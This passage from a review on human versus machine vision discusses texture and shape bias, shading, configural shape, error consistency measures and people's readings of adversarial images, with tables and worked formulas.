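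The researchers also tested images with the texture removed. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they might have failed on line drawings because these differed so much from their training images. Cue-conflict images are statistically closer to photographs, so the researchers gave those results more weight.

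To test whether the bias came from the architecture or from ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers also trained a BagNet restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right label 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on the repainted images. Tiny patches are therefore enough to do quite well on ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn anything harder. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images was also more robust than the ordinary one to almost every distortion tested, although it was less robust to blurring.

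In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described texture as shape at a fine scale. Networks can use that scale more easily because texture covers far more pixels than an object's boundary does. If Kriegeskorte is right, the border between texture and shape depends on where a researcher draws it, and a network's "texture" answer might be based on small shapes.

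### Texture, or small pieces of shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make roughly this argument, along with two others. They point out that the textures in the cue-conflict images carried colour and bits of outline, so a boat repainted with "chair texture" contains pieces of chair. The texture also covered the whole image, including the background, which added evidence for the texture's category because a convolutional network pools evidence over all positions. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's typical outline, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure which cue to use. The first two problems would inflate the networks' texture answers and the third would inflate people's shape answers, so the true gap could be smaller than the published one.

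Their more basic objection is that a conflict between cues shows which cue an observer follows, but not whether the observer depends on it. A driver who follows the satnav whenever it disagrees with the road signs may still get home without it.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much recognition accuracy fell. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the layout of the object, which they call global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter removes fine surface detail but mostly spares strong edges, and greyscale conversion removes colour. Each of the 20 participants saw a given photograph in only one version, shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a mask. They chose from 16 written names instead of icons,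 or pressed a button if they could not make out the image. The table gives Burgert and colleagues' figures for accuracy on the altered images, as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle (global shape) | 6 × 6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
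| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (image–text model) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was weak but only 28% when the parts were in pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the apparent texture bias in the cue-conflict test may have been a response to small shapes inside the textures. Modern training more than doubled the same architecture's score on the 6 × 6 shuffle, though EfficientNet shows that a newer network does not necessarily score well. CLIP scored within about three percentage points of people in every column.

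The comparison between 80% and 28% is less reliable than it looks because the two alterations were not equally severe. When Burgert and colleagues measured the alterations on 800 images, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference in the network's accuracy. They found similar patterns in a wider set of tests with other filters, including a blur that removes more texture, but that blur also removes more shape. They acknowledge that no filter can isolate one feature completely.

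They also note that shuffling adds a grid of false edges, which could disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape. Modern training methods often damage images in similar ways, such as by blanking out squares, so the improved ResNet-50 may have trained on something close to the test. Most of the photographs were the ones that a standard ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain many redundant cues, so people may cope with losing one more easily than they would in other pictures.

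Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a network trained on ImageNet relies on texture alone. It also shows that the features a network uses depend heavily on the kind of images involved. Smoothing impaired a ResNet-50 far more when it was trained on satellite images, where a field or a residential district looks much like a texture. On several sets of medical images, the network relied heavily on colour.

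Kayyam (2026) takes the opposite side in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that the architecture of purely feedforward convolutional networks makes them texture-biased and that more data or altered training images will not fix this. Kayyam also attributes much of the disagreement in the literature to differences in method, which is surely right. The claim about data is harder to reconcile with the ResNet-50 whose shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change in architecture, unless "seeing shape" means recognizing the arrangement of the whole object. Neither the cue-conflict score nor the 6 × 6 shuffle isolates that ability.

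### Shading and viewpoint

Swapping an object's texture in a photograph usually spoils its shading, because both are patterns of light and dark on the same surface. Shading carries a lot of information about shape. If cue-conflict images degrade shading, they make the shape harder to recognise, and a network may rely on texture because the procedure left less information about shape.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided the problem by rendering 3D computer models of 100 objects, ten in each of ten categories, from 12 directions. They combined every view with each of 100 textures and made two versions of each of the 120,000 combinations. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and the other was a flat silhouette filled with texture. In both,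 the texture stopped at the edge of the object and the background was black, so the texture did not have the extra area that Burgert and colleagues criticized.

The test covered five networks, two of them transformers and the other three ResNet-50s trained in different ways. With flat cut-outs, they classified an average of 35% of images by shape and 27% by texture. Adding shading raised the shape figure to 46% and lowered the texture figure to 19%, so shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. Even with the flat images, the ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56%, compared with 22% in the test by Geirhos and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the newer test kept texture out of the background, but the two tests also differed in their categories, their pictures and how they combined the pictures.

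Special training increased shape bias less on the flat images than the earlier results would suggest. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet had a shape bias of 58% on these images, and one trained partly on blurred pictures, to imitate infants' eyesight, reached 59%. The network that scored 81% in Geirhos and colleagues' study was trained only on repainted images, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a large gain on one set of conflict images may not predict a similar gain on another.

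People named the shape correctly on 87% of the flat images and 92% of the shaded ones. However, the experimenters told them to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in the next, while the networks received no instruction and produced their most probable category. The human figures therefore measure ability rather than preference. Cutler and colleagues reply that even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, the networks' shape score would be only about 61%, still below people's. This addresses the concern that the networks had recognised the shape but reported the texture.

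The scoring may still have favored some categories over others. The researchers scored each category by the total probability of its ImageNet labels. Fish had eleven labels and mug only one, so a network that spread its probability across many labels would tend to be scored as answering "fish". This could lower its accuracy on mugs for reasons unrelated to shape.

A second experiment tested how shading affects recognition from different angles. People named 95% of shapes seen from a typical angle, with or without shading. For atypical views, such as an animal from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading raised the networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points for typical views and 8 for atypical ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, which they need when the outline is uninformative. They also infer that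 networks process shading as another surface pattern, which helps most when it resembles the training photographs.

This interpretation is reasonable, but at 95% people had little room to improve on typical views, so the human half of the pattern could partly be a ceiling effect. To rule out an alternative explanation, the researchers retrained ViT, their best network, on the shaded images. It then recognized both flat and shaded pictures almost perfectly, even at atypical angles, so the flat pictures evidently contained enough information for a network to recognize the objects. However, the same 100 objects appeared in training and in the test, so ViT may have learned those particular outlines.

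Cutler and colleagues also retrained only ViT's final layer, keeping the earlier layers fixed, and its shape accuracy on the shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%. The earlier layers therefore already contained most of the information needed to identify the shapes, but the original final layer gave it too little weight. This fits Firestone's distinction between competence and performance, since a network can contain information that its answers don't reflect.

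There is also evidence that networks trained differently handle depth much better. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained on sequences of views, along with information about how the camera moved, match people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which they say no earlier computational method had done. The task differs from naming a mug with elephant skin, and the result doesn't overturn the one from Cutler and colleagues. But it makes it unlikely that neural networks as such are incapable of recovering three-dimensional form.

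### The right parts in the wrong places

An object's outline can keep all its local details while its overall shape is wrong. Nicholas Baker, the senior member of the group behind the shading study, had been working on this problem since 2018. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) reviews those first experiments. Networks classified a teapot with a golf ball's surface by that surface rather than by its shape. They did badly on silhouettes of animals and on glass ornaments that people easily recognised as animals or objects, and they could not classify outline drawings at all.

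But the networks did classify some silhouettes correctly, and Baker's team used these to find out how. When the team rearranged the parts of the silhouettes, which destroyed the overall form but kept many of the local edges, the networks mostly gave the same labels as before. In another version, the team kept the overall form and altered the fine detail of the contour. People still recognized the objects easily, but the networks could no longer classify them. This showed that the networks had used shape, but only the local shape of parts of the outline.

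In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) ran a cleaner test of whether networks use the arrangement of a shape's features. They took animal silhouettes apart and reassembled them the wrong way round, so that each had the right local features in the wrong relation to one another. People got worse at naming the animals, but the networks did not. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brainlike didn't produce the human pattern. This is one of the few tests in which doing well can count against a model. An observer that uses the arrangement must do worse when it is wrong, so a lack of impairment is evidence that a network doesn't use it.

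People can use configural shape without needing it every time, which reconciles this result with Burgert and colleagues' finding that people kept 96.5% of their accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle. The shuffled photographs still contained fur, colour and whole recognisable parts, any of which would be enough for recognition, whereas a silhouette has little besides the arrangement of its outline.

The designs so far share a weakness, which is that they make shape and texture compete or take one of them away. A system that was excellent at both would get no credit for it. Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, wanted a score for configural ability in its own right, and built it from pairs of pictures made out of the same pieces. Arranged one way, the pieces might form a wolf, and arranged another way, an elephant.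 An observer gets credit for a pair only by naming both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A system that only counts local features gets the same counts for both pictures, so it will tend to give the same answer twice. At most one of those answers can be right, so the pair scores zero. The measure also avoids the problem with the shape-bias ratio, because a network cannot get a high score while failing to recognise most of the images.

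Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, whose scores varied widely. The best were transformers trained either on unlabeled images or on images with text, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. To check whether a model could succeed by using the seams between pieces, the researchers included a BagNet whose small patches straddle those seams, and it scored at chance. When they prevented patches in the high-scoring transformers from exchanging information over long distances, performance collapsed. These models evidently combine widely separated parts of an image. This result is more positive than anything in Baker's line of work, and the test was designed so that local features could not explain it.

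This does not show that the models perceive wholes as people do. Models can integrate distant parts in many ways, and any way that tells the two arrangements apart is enough for the anagrams. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) went on to look for the mechanism inside the models, using a new measure of configural processing. They started from the premise that it was still an open question whether any current architecture supports humanlike perception of whole shapes.

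When an object's contour is broken into fragments, the viewer has to join them into a line before recognising the shape. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, gave 50 people and 1,038 networks fragmented black-and-white pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. People were accurate even with few fragments, while most of the networks did little better than guess. The exceptions were networks trained on around five billion images, which began to approach human performance.

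People also did better when the fragments were short lines running along the contour than when they were dots with no direction. This would be expected if they were linking each fragment to the next, since a line, unlike a dot, suggests where its neighbour should be. The networks that shared this advantage were better at the task overall, and the advantage grew with the amount of training data. The large networks therefore seem to have learned something like contour integration rather than only memorising more pictures, though a collection of five billion images must include many drawings. Smaller convolutional networks can also learn to integrate contours if researchers train them specifically to do so.

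Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published the most recent large comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in architecture and training. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal detail but removed the usual single outline. According to Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos*, Biyu He, who led the study at New York University, told reporters that no model fully reproduced the human pattern. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone.

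The follow-up experiment was a purer cue-conflict test. The researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses, a pattern that no animal has and that contains no parts of other objects, such as chairs. People still identified the outlines easily, but most networks did not. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail (Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

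These errors are understandable, because a field of small crosses does look like a crossword or chain mail, and both are ImageNet categories. A network that has to give one label to a picture containing a cat outline and a crossword pattern may have registered both. The experiment shows that networks usually label the picture by the small pattern and people by the outline, even when the pattern is free of the impurities that Burgert and colleagues found in the older images. Their criticism therefore cannot explain all of the original effect. However, small crosses are also shapes, so the result fits their view that networks rely on local shape as well as it fits the older view that networks rely on texture.

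### Why image–text models pass some tests and fail others

In the 6 × 6 shuffle, CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy and people kept 76.3%. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on both images and text did better than people at rapidly categorising photographs with large parts covered, whereas most models trained on images alone got much worse. In the study by Kato and colleagues, models of this general type were more humanlike on the whole but, according to cash.ch, lost that advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged in isolation.

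Most of this apparent contradiction can be explained by what each alteration leaves in the image. A shuffled photograph of a boat still contains patches of sail, hull and water. A partly covered photograph has fewer patches, but they are intact and in the right places. Someone who knows what sails look like can do well on both without using the boat's outline. A silhouette removes the patches and leaves only the outline. CLIP can therefore match people at recognising an object from patches but do worse than them at recognising it from its outline, and a test that scrambles the outline cannot reveal this weakness. The close match in Burgert and colleagues' table means that CLIP and people tolerate the loss of overall form about equally well, but it is not evidence that they use overall form equally when it is present.

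The visual anagrams complicate this, because recognising them does depend on how the pieces are arranged, and some image–text models are among the best at it. But the pieces still have surfaces and internal detail, so the model has familiar material to work with. Recognising an empty outline, or one filled with crosses, may be a separate ability. Neither test shows which ability is closer to how people recognise a cat at a glance.

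Training data provides another explanation. CLIP's training pictures came from the internet and must have included cartoons, logos, collages and silhouettes. A test image that was bizarre for a network trained on ImageNet photographs may be fairly ordinary for CLIP. *Comparative Vision Science* notes that training on vast and varied collections has made it harder to tell which images are new to a model. This makes a good score ambiguous. The captions might have trained the model to focus on what an object is instead of how its surface looks, as Burgert and colleagues suggest, or the collection might have contained similar pictures. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train matched models on the same images with and without captions. It is also unclear how much experience with such pictures a model should have for a fair comparison, since people have seen plenty of cartoons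 and silhouettes too.

The type of score also affects how humanlike a model appears. Burgert and colleagues divide each observer's accuracy by its own starting level, so an observer that is less accurate throughout can still appear to lose as little as a more accurate one. A model's average score over many alterations can look humanlike even when its score in one crucial condition does not. People and a model can also be equally accurate but fail on different pictures.

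*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could pick out the matching shape from a set of panels, without having to name any familiar object. Every model did far better than chance, and did well on simple matches. But when several things about a flat shape changed at once, such as its orientation and its surroundings, accuracy fell below 80%, while people stayed near 100%. When asked to explain their choices, the models usually gave general descriptions that would fit many different outlines, such as "narrow" or "bulky". A model that compared shapes in such terms would confuse those outlines. This is only a hint about the cause of the errors, because a model's explanation in words may not describe how it made its choice.

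### What altered images leave unsettled

Removing a cue shows how well an observer manages without it, but not how much the observer relied on it in the untouched photograph. The experiments with rearranged silhouettes show that people do rely on overall form, yet their performance barely fell when Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine large tiles. When cues are redundant, each can seem dispensable on its own, for networks as well as people. Combining alterations helps a little. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two features at a time, networks did best when mainly shape remained, worse with mainly texture and very poorly with only colour. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and the more cues an experimenter removes, the less the image resembles anything that people or networks normally have to recognise.

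Bowers and colleagues asked for controlled alterations in place of benchmarks of ordinary photographs. These alterations break up correlations that such benchmarks leave intact, but they also build the researcher's own categories into the result. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels across, and a 6 × 6 grid gives tiles of about 37. Burgert and colleagues call what the larger tiles disrupt "global" and what the smaller ones disrupt "local", but a tile of the same size may contain a whole bird in one photograph and part of an elephant's ear in another. There is no reason to expect a network's evidence to divide at 37 pixels, or at the edge of what a person would call a part. If the network uses a property that cuts across these divisions, a test built on them can detect that something went wrong without identifying that property.

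## Whether models make the same mistakes as people

A person and a network that each recognise 80 out of 100 distorted photographs have the same accuracy, whether they fail on the same 20 photographs or on 20 different ones. An observer that relies on outlines should struggle with a cat curled into a ball, while one that relies on fur should struggle with a cat in deep shade. The images an observer gets wrong are therefore better evidence of its method than the number of errors. David Green made a similar argument about hearing in the 1960s, and predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became good enough. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied Green's idea to vision models and proposed a measure called error consistency.

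### Correcting for chance

The obvious measure is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. But two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one. Error consistency corrects for this by asking how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

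expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The score κ is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to compare people's ratings. It is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

If a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a model classifies 80 correctly, their expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 images, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. They then both fail on five of the images, compared with the two expected by chance.

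The model has ten more failures than the person, so they must disagree on at least ten images. Their agreement can't exceed 0.90, and κ can't exceed 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. A κ of 0.62 would mean that the model failed on every image the person got wrong. Two observers with equal accuracies could get the same κ with much less overlap in their mistakes. A model can also get a lower κ just by becoming more accurate than people. If one observer makes no mistakes, observed and expected agreement are equal and κ is 0, however many the other makes.

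Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, suggest a helpful way to read the number. Imagine that the model copies the person's success or failure on a fraction c of the images, and on the rest succeeds or fails independently, with the same accuracy as the person. Then

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

and putting this into the formula gives κ = c. A κ of 0.3 between equally accurate observers is what you would get if one copied the other 30% of the time. When the accuracies differ, κ is c multiplied by a factor that depends on both of them. That factor is 1 if the person is right on exactly half the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend this condition for comparing people with models of varying accuracy.

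### Networks that err like one another

*Beyond accuracy* applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using people's answers from the earlier study of texture and shape. On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The κ with people was similar for CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had presented as the best model of the ventral stream (0.066), and for AlexNet, from 2012 (0.080). CORnet-S and ResNet-50 made very similar errors, with a κ of 0.711 between them.

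Some of this gap comes from differences in accuracy. Only the shape's category counts as correct on cue-conflict images, and standard networks usually answer with the texture, so their κ with people could not have been high. Silhouettes allow a fairer test because people got 75% of them right and the networks 54% on average, which permits a κ of up to about 0.56. Agreement between people and networks was higher on silhouettes, and it rose with a network's accuracy on ImageNet. On line drawings, it was close to zero and didn't rise with ImageNet accuracy.

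### The 2021 benchmark

The same laboratory then ran a much larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), with 17 sets of altered images. Twelve had distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation, most at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Ninety people gave 85,120 responses in a darkened room. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from 16 categories. Several people saw the same images, which an image-by-image comparison requires.

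The researchers tested 52 models and calculated κ separately for each strength of distortion. They left out the undistorted images and any condition in which people were less than 20% accurate, because people who are guessing make errors with no pattern to match. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
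| CLIP (image–text model) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, which earlier networks had not come close to doing, but they still made different errors from people. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet and far more accurate than people, yet its κ was about the same as AlexNet's. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022), a plain-language account of the study, adds that standard models failed on some images that every person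 recognised, and recognised some that no person did. The failures alone could mean that the models were simply weaker versions of a human observer, but such a model would not recognise images that no person did.

More accurate models made more humanlike errors on five of the image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), and accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly there. They did not on the other twelve, which included the noisy, rotated and low-contrast images. The way κ is calculated may partly explain the difference. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, so a model that improved came closer to human accuracy, which raised its highest possible κ. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement lowered their highest possible κ.

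The researchers found that CLIP's high score seems to depend on combining its kind of training with a transformer, because a ResNet-50 trained the same way did poorly. The size of CLIP's training set can't fully explain the score, since Noisy Student's training set was nearly as large. Label quality can't fully explain it either, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP was no more robust than an ordinary one.

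Networks also tended to agree with one another because they had trained on the same images. On repainted photographs, κ was 0.56 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.09 between ResNet-50 and a network with the same architecture trained on repainted images. But the network trained on repainted images was presumably much more accurate on them, which would by itself lower κ. The difference also almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

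### How precise the scores are

None of these scores came with a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new random sample from the experiment's images, with some images appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating κ. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score depends on which images were in the test.

The measured agreement between models and people depends a lot on which images are tested. In simulations with 400 images, the range containing 95% of the results was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. Most conditions in that benchmark had between 160 and 640 images. Averaging over many conditions makes the final scores steadier, and the central finding that people agree with one another more than models agree with them still held. But no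 model's range was clearly separate from that of the next model in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which uses some of the same data, a version of CLIP came first, and any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

Small differences in the table, such as the one between BiT-M and SWSL, should therefore carry little weight. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. An accuracy of about 50% would make κ easier to interpret, but 75% is a compromise that keeps participants motivated. Wichmann and Geirhos object to rankings more generally, because a model can be good in one respect and poor in another, and a single rank does not describe it well.

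### Newer models and harder pictures

Internet images used to train models already include plenty of blur and noise, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another scatters small pieces of other pictures over it, and a third makes alternate squares much lighter or darker. Nineteen students viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and chose from 16 categories, giving 11,400 responses in total.

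The average student was right 47.0% of the time and the best student 55.2%, while the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, reached 67.5%. Two vision-language models from 2024 also beat the average student, GPT-4o with 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50.2%. Their strengths differed from people's. GPT-4o scored 80.1% on the light and dark squares and 42.8% on the mosaics, while the average student scored 53.1% and 50.8%.

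Agreement with people on individual images stayed low for the models that Li and colleagues compared image by image, with κ reported as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that better performance now means less humanlike vision, and that models probably use the background when stickers hide nearly all of the object. The background explanation is plausible, since the stickers covered about 92% of the object at the highest strength. But each student saw different images, so each image had only one human answer, and the study could not measure how well people agreed with one another. Without that noise ceiling, it is hard to judge how poor a κ of 0.4 is.

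More recent vision-language models make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer to compare with people's. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) sorts the errors in models' descriptions of scenes by type. Older captioning systems often recognised something important but failed to mention it, which vision-language models rarely did. Some errors remained, such as a Gemini model mistaking a lamp for a second gun. Counting errors by type doesn't show whether people would make the same mistakes on the same pictures. Measuring error consistency could, but only with pictures difficult enough that both people and models fail fairly often.

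### Brief glimpses of everyday objects

Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used photographs from ObjectNet with no artificial distortion. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in odd places, such as a plate on a bed, which makes it harder for a network to identify an object by its usual background.

In the first experiment, 25 people saw 600 photographs from ten categories, each once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200, followed by a mask. They were 86% accurate at 50 milliseconds and 92% at 200. The researchers retrained the final layer of most of the networks to choose among the same categories. CoCa, an image–text model, also reached 92%, without retraining. The convolutional networks did especially badly on baskets, plates and vases. Kul and Wills had selected these categories because they were difficult for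 networks, without considering how difficult they were for people, so the size of the gap between networks and people isn't representative of household objects in general.

In the second experiment, instead of choosing from a short list, people typed a one-word name for each object and the models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, without any retraining for the task. On whole photographs, CoCa's accuracy fell from 92% with the short list to 70% without it, and the accuracy of people who saw each image for 50 milliseconds fell from 86% to 71%. People with unlimited time got 94%. When the researchers cropped out most of the background, people at 50 milliseconds reached 83% and CoCa 75%.

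Kul and Wills see the models' larger fall as a sign that human vision is more flexible, but some of the fall may come from having to make finer distinctions. The models chose from a list of 1,000 labels rather than naming objects freely, and the list includes close neighbours such as "cup" and "coffee mug". The categories also changed between the two experiments. A third experiment controlled for this by using the second experiment's categories but giving people and models nine options. People scored 86% and CoCa 92%, almost exactly as in the first experiment, so the change of task must account for most of the fall.

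The third experiment also compared answers image by image. The κ between people and the three transformer-based models, including CoCa, was between 0.77 and 0.82. These scores look far more humanlike than any in the 2021 benchmark, but they appear to measure whether two observers chose the same category, and observers who are usually right will usually choose the same one. With nine equally common categories, two observers with accuracies of 86% and 92% would have a κ of about 0.77 even if their errors were unrelated. Kul and Wills warn that greater accuracy can raise agreement without any similarity in strategy.

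They also found that people and models often gave different wrong answers to the same image, especially in the naming task. People who glimpsed a helmet called it a ball, a mug, a bowl or a plate, probably because they had seen only its rounded shape. Error consistency would count a person who said "ball" and a model that said "doormat" as agreeing, since both were wrong.

### What an average person hides

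Most comparisons combine the results of several people, and the combined result may not describe any of them. Suppose half of a group recognises every mug and 60% of the helmets, and the other half recognises every helmet and 60% of the mugs. The group's average is 80% for both objects, so a model with those scores would match the average but nobody in the group. Averaging error consistency (κ) over people has a similar weakness. A model with a κ of 0.6 with half the participants and 0 with the rest has the same average as a model with a κ of 0.3 with everyone, though the first model may use the same strategy as half the participants.

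Kul and Wills looked for such differences among 398 people, who took the third experiment online and saw each image for 50 milliseconds. For every pair of the nine categories, they recorded whether a person's accuracy was higher on one or about equal on both. These comparisons made up the person's pattern, and the participants produced 103 different patterns. The most common was roughly equal accuracy in all nine categories, which 65% of participants showed. CoCa was the only model that showed it too. Most of the participants' departures from this pattern involved helmets. The convolutional networks did well on the categories chosen as easy for machines and poorly on those chosen as difficult.

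This is a better comparison than one with an average, but an observer that does well on everything also shows the "about equal everywhere" pattern. We can therefore learn little from CoCa's match about how it recognises a plate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the pattern, though, because one of the vision transformers scored about 90% overall and did not show it.

To check whether the patterns were stable, the researchers tested everyone again after a five-minute break filled with anagrams. Only 60% of people kept the same pattern. The number of patterns fell to 71, and the share of people with equal accuracy everywhere rose to 80%. Some of the variety in the first session was therefore noise or inexperience rather than a lasting difference between people. Even a stable pattern would not prove that a person had a distinct strategy, since someone may do badly on helmets because of poor eyesight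 or unfamiliarity with them.

### When an image is hard for everyone

The formula for expected agreement treats every image as equally difficult, although images vary in difficulty. Suppose 80 of 100 images are clear and 20 are very dark. Two observers each recognise 95% of the clear images and 20% of the dark ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both have an accuracy of 80%, so their expected agreement is 0.68. They actually agree on 90.5% of the clear images and 68% of the dark ones, or 86% overall, so κ is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, about 0.56. This is higher than the average κ between people on cue-conflict images, only because darkness removes information that any observer would need.

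Wrong labels have the same effect. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and if a photograph of a cup is labelled "vase", two observers who recognise the cup will both be marked wrong. The 2021 benchmark calculated κ separately for each strength of distortion, which removes some of the differences in difficulty, but a dark photograph of a cat is still harder to recognise than a bright one with the same amount of noise.

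Shared errors therefore can't prove that two observers share a strategy. Even observers who agree on every image may use different methods, like the two people adding 27 and 35. A low κ is more informative, since observers who use the same method should tend to fail on the same images. But *Beyond accuracy* overstates this by saying that a κ of zero means two observers use different strategies. A perfect observer always gets zero, and so would two people whose only errors came from blinking, even if they used the same strategy.

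The most convincing evidence that people and networks make different mistakes comes from comparing agreement within each group to agreement between them. If the same images were hard for everyone, people would agree with networks about as well as networks agree with each other. When each group agrees internally but the two groups don't agree with each other, despite similar accuracies, which images are hard must depend on whether the observer is a person or a network.

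## Images generated from models and shown to people

Scrambled photographs and silhouettes test only the cues that a researcher thought to alter. Tests that use images generated from a network depend less on guesses about which cues matter. As with feature visualisations, a researcher adjusts the pixels until the network gives a chosen response, such as the label "guitar" or the same internal activity that a photograph of a cat produces. Here, though, the researcher then shows the image to people and asks what they see. If the network responds to the same things as people do, the image should look like a guitar or a cat.

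### Guessing the machine's label

Adversarial images include slightly altered photographs and fooling images. Fooling images are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network labels confidently, such as coloured static labelled "armadillo". For years hardly anyone tested how people interpreted either kind, though both seemed to show that networks and people have little in common.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with five published sets of images. In the first, people saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels. One was the label AlexNet had given the image, and the other was drawn at random from the rest of the set. People guessed which label was the machine's and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They still did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice,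 such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a golden blob. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The result was much the same when the researchers asked "What is this?", so it didn't depend on people trying to think like a machine.

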